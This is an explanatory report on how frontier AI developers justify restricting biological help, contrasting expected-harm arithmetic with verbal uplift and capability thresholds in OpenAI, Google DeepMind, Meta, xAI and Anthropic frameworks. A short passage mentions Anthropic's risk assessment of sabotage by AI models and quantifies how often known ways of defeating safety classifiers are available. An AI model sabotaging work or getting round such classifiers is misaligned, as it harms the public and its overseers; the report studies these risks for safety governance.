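# Expected-harm figures and verbal uplift judgments in AI developers' biological risk decisions

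## What expected harm and uplift mean in a decision to restrict an AI model

General-purpose AI models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions across most of science, including biology. The knowledge that helps a student grow a cell culture or a company design a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. The developers of the most capable models therefore withhold some kinds of help with biology and publish documents explaining why. In those documents, they mostly describe the danger in words and rarely estimate how many deaths a restriction prevents.

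Expected harm combines how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. Uplift is how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than with other resources, such as the internet.

### How developers restrict biological help

A developer usually restricts a model's help with biology in several layers. It trains the model to refuse certain requests. It runs classifiers, separate programs that check questions and answers and block prohibited content. It exempts vetted users, such as researchers whose legitimate work needs the blocked material. It also protects the model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained model, because a thief with a copy could run it without the classifiers. Anthropic commits to classifiers, exemptions for trusted users and security controls in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks.

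The developer, in order, tests the model, compares the results with a threshold, chooses safeguards and releases the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one version of this process. Staff run automated tests on a variant of the model that almost never refuses, to measure what an attacker might extract. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results. It can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper work, such as expert probing or laboratory studies. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways in which severe harm could come about, match safeguards to each and measure how well the safeguards work. The committee then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company's leadership decides. The developer publishes a system card with the model, which reports its safety tests and conclusions.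 Anthropic also issues a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the risk from all its models together; the first came out in February 2026.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was redrafting its framework for reasons related to cybersecurity, not biology. In a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI still described a staged process in which it evaluates both the model and its safeguards during research, internal use and external release, with a safety review required before each move to the next stage.

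### Severity thresholds and capability thresholds

A severity threshold is the number of deaths or dollars in damage above which a harm counts as severe or catastrophic, regardless of its probability. OpenAI calls a harm severe when thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or when economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The California and New York statutes set much lower thresholds, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than one billion dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and gives no general figure, though for novel weapons it has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19.

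A capability threshold describes a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it or the developer cannot rule out that it has. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain known weapons and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop novel weapons.

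Other companies use similar wording. In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared the thresholds of six member companies as of May 2025 and found that they were slight variations on one idea: whether the model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise. The Forum concedes that there is no agreed measure of "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, so each developer has to judge for itself how much help is too much.

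Some industries use a more direct kind of limit, a ceiling on likelihood and severity taken together. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call this a risk threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Britain's nuclear regulator, for instance, treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. An AI developer could use such a ceiling when setting a capability threshold and when judging the risk that remains after safeguards.

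### Expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of each harmful outcome times its size, summed over outcomes:

expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + …

Here p is the probability of an outcome over some period and h is the harm it would do. If harm is measured in deaths and the period is a year, the result is expected deaths per year. An event with a 0.1% chance each year of killing one million people accounts for 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000, expected deaths a year. A second event with a 1% chance each year of killing 1,000 people would add only 10, for a total of 1,010.

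The figure is an average over possibilities. In 999 years out of 1,000 the large event kills nobody, and in the remaining year it kills a million people. The chance of at least one such event in a century is about 9.5%. A disease that killed exactly 1,000 people every year would have the same expected deaths, and so would a 10% yearly chance of an event that kills 10,000. People disagree about whether to treat these cases as equally bad. Regulators often avoid the question. Koessler and colleagues observe that, for deaths, regulators more commonly set several pairs of likelihood and severity than one combined number.

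For deliberate attacks, Anterola and colleagues define the expected harm of one attack pathway as the number of attempts per year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm of a success. The harm added by AI is the difference between expected harm with and without AI, summed over all pathways. In the example above, two attempts a year, each with a 0.05% chance of success, would produce the 0.1%. If a model raised the chance per attempt to 0.075%, expected deaths would rise from 1,000 to 1,500 a year, and the model would account for the additional 500. The result would be the same if the model instead led to a third attempt each year without changing the chance of success. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues give only the formula, because they find the available evidence too thin to support a number.

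### Uplift, and what it needs beside it

Researchers usually measure uplift by giving two groups the same task, one with the AI model and one without it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, compared participants who had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet with participants who had only the internet, as both groups attempted a common laboratory procedure. The study was too small to yield a statistically significant result. If 30% of the o1 group and 20% of the other group had succeeded, a researcher could have reported the uplift as ten percentage points or as a factor of 1.5.

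*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word presupposes an improvement that the evidence does not always show.

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) gives a worked example of how uplift affects expected harm. It uses scores from an OpenAI exercise with 100 participants, all of whom had the internet and half of whom also had a chatbot. Experts marked the participants' written answers from 0 to 10 on five tasks, which correspond roughly to five steps of an attack. Walsh treated the marks as stand-ins for the probability of success at each step, drew from them 10,000 times in a simulation and multiplied across the steps. With the size of the attack fixed at a notional 100,000 deaths, the expected number of deaths was 500 without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

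Those totals imply success rates of 0.5% and 1.7%, an uplift factor of 3.4. Because the success rates of the steps multiply, a gain of about 28% at each step is enough to produce it. The numbers are only illustrative, since a good written answer is far from a successful attack and the original exercise found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The overall success rates are also for a single attempt, so an analyst would need to know how often anyone tries in order to convert them into deaths per year.

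That missing quantity is the base rate, the yearly probability of an attack without AI help. An uplift factor multiplies the base rate, so the same factor can mean very different numbers of deaths. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Uplift also depends on who the user is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, finds that lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting help but still lack expertise and practical skill, while organised groups can pool skills and turn information into operations. States may gain little relative to their already high capability, but even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms because of their staff and equipment. The review also warns against comparing uplift figures across written tests, computer analyses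 and laboratory trials.

Uplift depends on the comparison point as much as on the user. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. A developer that instead compares each new model with the tools available at the time may find a small uplift every time, even as the total help available keeps growing.

Marginal and absolute risk also differ in the comparison they use. Marginal risk is the risk that one developer's model adds to what exists without it. Absolute risk is the risk if all developers had similar models and practices. Suppose expected deaths would be 1,000 a year with no AI help and 1,500 once capable models are in wide use. A company that releases the first such model adds at most 500 deaths a year. A company that releases the fifth, when the other four are already on sale without restrictions, may add almost none, though the absolute figure is still 1,500. Koessler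 and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether the baseline should include competitors' models or the company's own earlier ones.

### Four ways to state the reason for a restriction

Developers differ in how much of this calculation they write down. The scale below runs from least to most, with example sentences invented for an imaginary developer.

| Step | What the developer states | Invented example |
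|---|---|---|
| 1 | A severity threshold alone | "We block this help because a successful attack could kill more than 10,000 people." |
| 2 | Likelihood in words | "We think it unlikely, though not negligibly so, that the model would enable an attack on that scale." |
| 3 | Some factors in figures | "In our trial, novices with the model completed the task twice as often as novices with only the internet." |
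| 4 | The full product | "Without the block, we estimate that the yearly chance of an attack that kills one million would rise from 0.1% to 0.15%, which adds 500 expected deaths a year." |

A justification at step 4 is explicit reasoning, meaning that it gives the probability, the size of the harm and their product. Luca Righetti of the research institute GovAI has published an estimate of this kind for lone attackers assisted by AI. Implicit reasoning also relies on likelihood and size together but gives no figure for at least one of them. Real documents can fall between steps. For example, Anthropic, which has its own definition of expected damages, gives a rough estimate of size alongside a verbal rating of risk.

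A developer that stops at step 1, 2 or 3 may still be weighing expected harm. Even a severity threshold used alone involves some judgment of likelihood, because ordinary tools and textbooks could figure in some chain of events that kills thousands, and no developer restricts them all. OpenAI makes part of that judgment explicit by requiring a plausible causal pathway to severe harm before it tracks a category of capability, which is a test of probability that doesn't use a number.

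Verbal likelihoods can hide a multiplication of probability by harm in the same way. For example, a developer might block one kind of help because it sees a "very low" chance of a million deaths, but allow another kind with the same "very low" chance of ten deaths. The two decisions differ only because the number of deaths does. If the developer privately takes "very low" to mean 1 in 10,000 a year, it has refused to accept 100 expected deaths a year and has accepted 0.001. Its tolerance lies somewhere between those figures, even if no one at the company has calculated it.

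An uplift ratio leaves out the base rate, which is needed to calculate expected harm. For an event that would kill a million people, doubling a yearly chance of one in a thousand adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, but doubling a chance of one in a billion adds only 0.001. A company that weighs expected harm and restricts a model because it doubles novices' success has therefore assumed, perhaps without noticing, a base rate well above one in a billion.

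Koessler and colleagues argue that any company that releases a model necessarily accepts some risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. They reason that a company that does not state its tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders then find that tolerance hard to examine.

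However, a restriction does not reliably show that a developer has implicitly weighed expected harm. The developer may block help with weapons because it refuses to take part at any probability, because the law requires it, or because it plans for the worst case regardless of the odds. Koessler and colleagues themselves observed in 2024 that companies seemed to look mostly at whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and much less at how likely that was. A company that reasons this way is not weighing expected harm, even implicitly, but its published explanation may be identical to that of a company that is.

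## The case most developers make for judging uplift in words

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each describe in words the kind of biological help that would be too dangerous to release without safeguards, then judge whether a model can give it. None of the biological thresholds discussed below puts a number on the chance of an attack. Anthropic works similarly, though it adds rough estimates of damage. The companies rely on verbal judgments mostly because, before a release, they can test what a model knows and how well it solves laboratory problems, but not how many people will try to build a weapon with it.

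### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI set its biological thresholds in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. In August 2026 the company announced a rewrite, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked to models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, but the biological thresholds have so far stayed in place. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still separates the tests for High biological capability from those for Critical.

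OpenAI pairs each threshold with a risk. A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known threats, and the risk is a significantly "increased likelihood and frequency" of attacks by non-state groups. A model reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole engineering process through connected equipment without human involvement. OpenAI writes that the spread of such an ability "could cause millions of deaths", and it commits to halting further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

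The framework therefore covers both parts of expected harm, with frequency described in words and deaths given in round numbers. But an analyst couldn't finish the calculation, because "significantly" could describe a rise from one attack a century to two or from one a decade to five. At Critical, the number of deaths is larger and the likelihood is only "could".

OpenAI has also changed its severity threshold over time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, defined a catastrophe as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of "many individuals". The 2025 version replaced "many" with thousands. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, and it counts a risk as severe from 50 deaths or one billion dollars in damage in a single incident. OpenAI (2026) describes the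 Preparedness Framework as the foundation for the newer document, whose biological tiers repeat the earlier High and Critical wording almost exactly.

The two documents use the same description of a dangerous ability, but one sets the minimum harm at 50 deaths and the other at thousands, so OpenAI evidently did not derive the description from the death figure. It uses the figure to help choose which subjects to watch and the description to decide when to act.

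In the newer document, OpenAI writes that it estimates "the severity and probability of harm" for biological and similar risks and considers both when it judges the risk left after safeguards. It publishes three tiers of ability rather than these estimates. The company evidently weighs probability internally, but a reader cannot tell whether anyone there writes down a number.

### Google DeepMind's "expected harm"

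Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) comes closest to using the language of expected harm. A model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when the help it gives to people with low to medium resources, in a set of reference scenarios, results in "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the threshold in May 2025 was a substantial increase in such a person's "ability to cause a mass casualty event". Expected harm also depends on how likely someone is to use that ability.

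Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe" and no probability, and its framework's glossary defines more than a dozen other terms but not "expected harm". Read literally, the wording sets a very low bar. Suppose a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills one million people from 0.1% to 0.1001%. That would add one expected death a year from an attack of severe scale. Google DeepMind surely does not mean to impose its strictest safeguards over so small a change, so it must have some minimum increase in mind, which it leaves to its assessors' judgment.

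Version 3.1 also added a lower level, for help that creates a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". Google DeepMind gives no figure for the boundary between significant and severe harm.

In its framework, Google DeepMind considers likelihood again when it decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. Its assessors may look at how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, what competing models offer, and how often people have tried to misuse models of similar ability. If the data suggest many attempts, the safeguards have to be stronger. The frequency of attempts is in effect a base rate, but the assessors use it only to decide in which direction to adjust, not how much. The company acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

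In its advice on protecting model weights, Google DeepMind weighs a large harm against a low likelihood without giving a figure for either. It reasons that a stolen model could do great damage because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, but that the attackers who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it from a well-defended company. It therefore recommends a middling level of security, aimed at insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

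In the post that introduced version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) promised "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", meaning that somebody formally decides whether the risk is acceptable. That decision need not rest on a published probability and death toll.

### Meta and xAI

Meta bases its thresholds on outcomes. It describes a catastrophe, works out how an attacker might cause it, and asks how much a model would help. The Frontier Model Forum quotes two of the biological conditions as they stood in May 2025. One is that small groups with low or moderate skill gain enough scientific and operational ability to succeed at complex biological work, and the other is that such groups can "consistently execute" complex laboratory procedures. With the word "consistently", the second condition requires reliable practical success, where a good written answer might otherwise have been enough.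 Neither condition includes the likelihood that such a group exists or would attack.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a different approach in the draft framework it released in February 2025. It promised heightened safeguards for requests that carry a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or over one billion dollars in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A revision that August added a numerical target, under which the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the requests that xAI restricts. That number measures how often the safeguards fail in a test. It gives no indication of how often a failure would lead to an attack.

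The table places these documents on the four-step scale, which runs from a severity threshold alone (step 1) to the full product of probability and harm (step 4).

| Developer and document | Biological threshold | Size of harm | Likelihood | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (High) | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | In words: "increased likelihood and frequency" | 2 |
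| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Almost the same wording (Tier 2) | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | Estimated, according to OpenAI, but not published | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | "Severe", with no figure | Implied by "expected", with no figure | 2 |
| Meta, as of May 2025 | Low-skill groups "consistently execute" complex laboratory work | No figure in the threshold | None in the threshold | 1 at most |
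| xAI, draft of February 2025 | Requests that carry a risk of mass death | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion | In words: foreseeable and non-trivial | 2 |

### How system cards state the conclusion

System cards can reach step 3 because they report test scores. Companies still express their conclusions from those scores in words, often by stating what they could not rule out.

OpenAI set the pattern in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a browser and other software for a user. The company said it was treating the system as High in biology and turning on the matching safeguards as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI has since written the practice into its governance framework, where it reports having treated models as over a threshold when it was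 "unable to rule out" that they had reached it.

This outcome follows from the kind of tests the company uses. OpenAI points out that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't show that it has. For example, a model that badly fails a written exam on laboratory troubleshooting is unlikely to be of much use to a novice in a real laboratory. A model that passes may still not be much use, because the novice has to do the work by hand. As models improve, they pass more of these exams, so the evidence that once ruled out danger disappears some time before any direct evidence of danger arrives. A company in that position has to choose a default, and OpenAI assumes that the model has crossed the threshold.

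OpenAI applied the same rule to cybersecurity in August 2026. After new test results on its Astra model, the company announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities".

For biology, the most recent system cards report test results separately from the judgment about risk. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October for a model built for the life sciences, lists separate results for troubleshooting, knowledge relevant to biological risk and several prediction tasks. It then describes safeguards, starting with "trust-based access". Under the Preparedness Framework, such access rests on the idea that the people admitted will not use the model in a way that creates a risk of severe harm. That is a claim about how likely those users are to attack, and the company bases it on vetting them.

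Google DeepMind reaches a similar kind of verdict. Its staff run "early warning evaluations" and set alert thresholds slightly below each critical level, so that they get a warning before a model reaches it. When a model has reached no critical level, Google DeepMind deems its risk acceptable because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. The capability test is enough to judge such a model, so nobody has to estimate how many attackers there are.

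### Testing abilities when attack rates are unknown

The companies judge uplift in words mainly because they can measure abilities but not attacks. OpenAI monitors a danger closely only if it can construct or adopt tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Nuclear weapons fail that condition, despite the obvious scale of the harm, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and nobody can fully study the threat outside a classified setting. OpenAI therefore moved them to a list of subjects for further research.

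Past attacks are little help in estimating the missing rate. In a note to its framework, OpenAI says that experience with earlier releases is useful for existing risks, but that a new kind of risk may call for strong safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". Counting past events would give a new kind of attack a rate of zero, which is too low, so an analyst would have to rely on opinion to estimate the rate.

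Biosecurity specialists reached a similar view long before chatbots existed. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues cite a National Academies panel which concluded that it is futile to predict exactly how future terrorists or hostile states will misuse biology. Pannu and colleagues recommend that evaluators test for dangerous abilities rather than for particular pathogens or threat scenarios. They note that lists of pathogens give clear rules but also create false confidence, since new techniques can produce dangers that are not listed.

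Pannu and colleagues' argument supports the companies only in part. They write mainly about models trained on biological data, and they object to building evaluations around threat scenarios, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all use to decide where to set thresholds. They also make their own judgment about expected harm. They want evaluators to start with abilities that could lead to pandemics, and they acknowledge that this departs from ordinary biosafety practice, which pays more attention to smaller and more common accidents. Their priority implies that the greater size of pandemics outweighs their lower likelihood.

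The Frontier Model Forum presents capability thresholds as a compromise between risk thresholds and limits on the computing power used in training. A risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, measures the danger directly, but the Forum considers it hard to apply reliably because future risks are so uncertain. A computing limit is easy to apply but gives little information about biological danger. A capability threshold is easier to apply than a risk threshold and measures the danger more directly than a computing limit.

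In January 2024 OpenAI published the exercise with 100 participants whose scores Walsh later turned into an illustrative death toll. OpenAI did not estimate deaths itself, and said that turning such results into a calibrated threshold for risk was difficult. Models have become far more capable since then, but in 2025 the Frontier Model Forum still listed how performance on tests translates into risk among the field's open questions.

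This is a good reason to distrust any precise number of deaths, but a weaker reason to think that a capability threshold avoids the problem. A company that treats help for novices as dangerous has already assumed that some novices would attack if they had the skill. With a threshold, though, the company needs to make that assumption only when it writes or revises the threshold, with time to consult outside experts, and does not have to argue about it again before each release.

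### Precaution

Companies also defend verbal judgments as a way to act before the evidence is complete. OpenAI writes in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it wants to be proactive "given the stakes." Too much caution delays some researchers and frustrates some customers, while too little could lead to a very large number of deaths, which the company could not undo.

A rule such as "treat the model as High unless the tests rule it out" assigns the burden of proof without requiring an estimate of either quantity. An explicit calculation would require staff to state the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, just when they know least about it. If they guessed too low, the resulting figure could be used to argue for release.

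As a further precaution, OpenAI treats every test of a model's abilities as a lower bound. Users keep finding better prompts and better software to wrap around a model, so a determined attacker may get more out of it a year after release than the company saw beforehand. The company writes that it takes this uncertainty into account, and its newer framework refers to "appropriate safety margins" but does not state how wide they are.

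The lack of a stated probability matters more as models improve. "Cannot rule out" covers both a model with a 2% chance of having crossed the threshold and one with a 70% chance, and it triggers the same safeguards for each. Once a company has put one model at High on this basis, it is unlikely to put a stronger successor lower, so the label soon stops distinguishing one flagship model from the next. The company must then rely on the Critical level to tell them apart, where a positive finding has much more serious consequences for it. A precautionary rule that is easy to follow when it requires more safeguards will be harder to follow when it requires a company to halt development.

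### Speed and clarity

OpenAI says it relies on automated tests partly because developers release models often. Improvements in reasoning have let the company produce better models without the long training runs it once needed. It therefore sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have crossed a capability threshold, and runs the same tests on each release. It periodically checks the automated results with slower, deeper work.

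A company would not have to estimate expected deaths from scratch each time. The number of would-be attackers and the size of a plausible attack change slowly, so the company could keep those figures fixed for a year and update only the uplift. The argument that verbal judgments are faster therefore applies to the first estimate and to disputes about it, but has less force against later estimates.

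Clarity is a stronger argument for words. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a person could do with the model's help, so an engineer can design a test and a biologist can say whether it is realistic. No comparable test exists for 500 expected deaths a year. A described ability also connects directly to an action. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical. The company removed the "low" and "medium" levels from its framework in 2025 because they had played no part in its decisions.

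The descriptions are less clear in borderline cases. The Frontier Model Forum warns that safety standards may be hard to compare between companies because each developer decides for itself how much help is "significant" or "meaningful". Suppose two developers each ran the same trial and found that 30% of novices succeeded with the model and 20% without it. One could call the difference meaningful and add safeguards, while the other could call it modest and release the model without them, and both would have followed their frameworks. The Forum suggests that the industry agree on what counts as significant, but it does not propose a figure.

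The Forum notes that information alone may not be enough for an attacker, who also needs a laboratory and materials. It recommends using the novice threshold mainly to decide whether to assess a model further or add safeguards. It advises companies to base the decision on several kinds of evidence, since a single test is unlikely to be conclusive, but finds it unclear what combination would be enough. In OpenAI's framework, the final determination likewise reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

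Developers' policies are similarly vague about how much risk may remain after a model crosses a capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, describes the purpose of these policies as keeping risks "at an acceptable level". OpenAI says safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what that means. A commentary on that update, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, approved of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, another outside commentary, welcomed the new lower level and the stricter security but criticised the framework for relying on internal judgment with little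 external accountability.

OpenAI does ask for figures at one point in this process, when its staff set the performance level each safeguard must reach. The company can test a classifier against thousands of prohibited requests and count the failures. It has no comparable way to count the people who would send such a request in earnest, or to learn how many of them would attempt an attack.

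## How Anthropic combines rough damage estimates with verbal risk ratings

Anthropic goes a little further than OpenAI and Google DeepMind by publishing a definition of expected harm, which it calls "expected" damages, and disclosing that its staff sometimes estimate it. It has not published a probability or a death toll for an attack that its models might assist. In its biological risk decisions since May 2025, the company has given a verbal rating alongside test scores and a few damage figures.

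### Precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Until May 2025, Anthropic kept all its models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), a baseline set of protections. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect that month, required stricter protections, ASL-3, for any model that reached an earlier form of the CB-1 threshold, which also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. If staff could not show that a model was sufficiently below the threshold, the company would treat the model as having crossed it.

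Anthropic applied the stricter ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not determined that the model needed them, but it could not rule that out. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on proxy tests for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections later. It released Claude Sonnet 4, which had made smaller gains, under ASL-2.

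Under ASL-3, classifiers block a narrow range of information relevant to biological weapons, and Anthropic pays outside researchers who find weaknesses in them.

Anthropic justified the threshold in words, saying that a model with this ability "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to cause such damage and that it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match. It promised to keep risk at "acceptable levels" but set no figure for them in its summary of the thresholds. It withheld details of the attacks it had in mind because publishing them might encourage someone to try. It also said its analysis was uncertain about the number of potential attackers, so outsiders had no base rate and Anthropic apparently had no firm one.

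Anthropic explained its concern more fully that September in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), which placed AI-assisted biological attacks among "low-probability/high-impact" scenarios. It argued that an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and that cheaper laboratory materials and better AI models were removing obstacles that had once protected the public. It summarized the risk as a "combination of high consequences and increasing plausibility". These correspond to the two factors of expected harm, severity and likelihood, but the summary describes the likelihood only as rising, without a number.

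In a footnote to the same post, Anthropic disclosed "healthy debate" inside the company about the size of the risk and the company's ability to estimate it meaningfully. So Anthropic gave no number in 2025 at least partly because staff disagreed about whether one would be meaningful.

### Expected damages in the February 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic introduced version 3 of its policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of a later Anthropic system card, the new version puts less emphasis on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains the first set of these assessments. It has a chapter on each of four dangers: sabotage by AI models, automated research that moves too fast, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones. Each chapter ends with a verbal rating.

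Anthropic defines expected damages in an appendix on how it picks these dangers from a much longer list. The leading criterion is a combination of high potential damages and high likelihood, and a footnote to it gives the definition, which matches the usual formula for expected harm. Anthropic says it sometimes roughly estimates this quantity and at other times reasons informally about which dangers would score high on it.

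The footnote is about how Anthropic chooses which dangers to study. Anthropic does not say that it makes a rough damage estimate when it rates a particular model or decides what to block, so the footnote is not evidence of how the company arrived at its safeguards.

Under another criterion in the same appendix, Anthropic gives lower priority to attacks that have historically been rare or less damaging, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. Anthropic writes that terrorists have rarely used biological weapons and have caused limited casualties with them. Its case for ranking biological attacks near the top of the list therefore depends on the claim that AI will change this pattern, which is also the claim it has the least direct evidence for.

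The report contains one explicit multiplication, though it is in the chapter on sabotage and doesn't concern biology. Anthropic considers AI models that raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half, and concludes that the expected harm from sabotage would then be about half the expected harm from the catastrophe itself. If the catastrophe has a yearly probability p and does harm h, its expected harm is p × h, and raising p by half adds 0.5 × p × h. The comparison holds whatever p and h are, so Anthropic doesn't need to estimate either. But this method cannot show whether the added harm is ten deaths a year or ten thousand.

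### "Substantial" expected harm and "very low" risk

Among known weapons, Anthropic gives most attention to biological agents that could cause a pandemic, because it considers the possible consequences so severe that the expected harm is "substantial" even if few people ever attempt an attack. Chemical weapons rank lower because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic total, which would give the authorities chances to notice. Anthropic thus ranks the two by expected harm without giving a number for either.

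Anthropic treats the effect of AI in a similar way. It says preliminary analysis suggests that AI could "materially increase the likelihood" of chemical and biological attacks, although the methods remain very uncertain. For this it cites Luca Righetti's report for GovAI, which puts figures on the risk, but it doesn't repeat those figures. Anthropic argues that even a modest increase in the chance of such an attack deserves high priority, partly because defences are hard to build and there may be no early warning.

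Figures do appear where the company describes how bad a pandemic can be. Anthropic quotes several estimates of what COVID-19 cost:

| What the estimate covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| World output lost in 2020 and 2021 (United Nations, mid-2020) | Nearly $8.5 trillion |
| World output lost from 2020 to 2025 (International Monetary Fund) | $28 trillion |
| Total harm to the United States, including health and loss of life (Institute for Progress) | About $16 trillion, with a range of $10–22 trillion |
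| Deaths above the normal level, worldwide | 7–13 million |

These figures come from a natural pandemic. Anthropic offers them as a guide to scale and does not estimate how likely a deliberate release would be to cause comparable damage. It also says that the share of an attack's damage fairly attributable to AI would depend on the case. That share should be smaller if the attacker would have succeeded anyway, only more slowly, than if the attacker could not have started without the model.

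The company then rates the contribution of its models to catastrophic risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". This rating covers only what Anthropic's own models add once the safeguards are in place, whereas the "substantial" expected harm described elsewhere in the chapter refers to the danger of biological attacks as a category. The company believes that its strongest models would pose a very significant danger without the classifiers, so the safeguards account for much of the difference between the two ratings.

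The phrase "very low" can cover very different amounts of expected harm. Suppose a pandemic would kill ten million people, which is within the range quoted for COVID-19. If the models add 1 in 10,000 to its annual probability, that is 1,000 expected deaths a year. If they add 1 in 10 million, it is one. Many people would call both probabilities very low, and some would also call both "not negligible" given what is at stake.

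Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its stronger models meet the threshold for known weapons, and it gives three reasons why its test results do not settle this. It does not know enough about the skills of likely attackers. Experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up in a laboratory and struggle to put into words. And the company has to test models on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

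That uncertainty no longer affects the restriction. Since the release of Opus 4, Anthropic has required ASL-3 for every model of similar or greater general ability, and it reserves its most expensive trials for weaker models that might qualify for lighter protection. Opus 4 kept ASL-3 even though its result in a written uplift trial, 2.53 times the control group's score, was below the company's threshold of 2.8. ASL-3 began as a temporary precaution for Opus 4 and became the default within nine months.

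Anthropic does give a number for its safeguards. In May 2025 it expected publicly known ways of defeating them to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, and by February it believed the true figure was lower. The probability of an attack also depends on factors this figure doesn't measure, such as how many people would be looking for a way to defeat the safeguards on the days when one is available.

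The company also lets some people past the classifiers. As of February, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, a few hundred other users had them, and Anthropic offered a version without the classifiers to US government users with security clearances. In November 2025 it had begun exempting individual employees instead of whole organisations. Each exemption requires the company to judge, through vetting, that the person is very unlikely to attempt an attack.

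### Novel weapons: three unlikely steps

Novel weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19, but Anthropic says that a well-resourced group would have to try to design one in breach of international agreements, succeed, and then release it, on purpose or by accident. The company considers each step plausible but the whole sequence "highly unlikely".

This amounts to multiplying probabilities without giving the numbers. If each of the three steps has a 20% chance over some period, given the one before, the whole sequence has a 0.8% chance. If each has a 5% chance, the whole sequence has a 0.0125% chance, which is 64 times lower. The description fits either case, and so would a wide range of restrictions.

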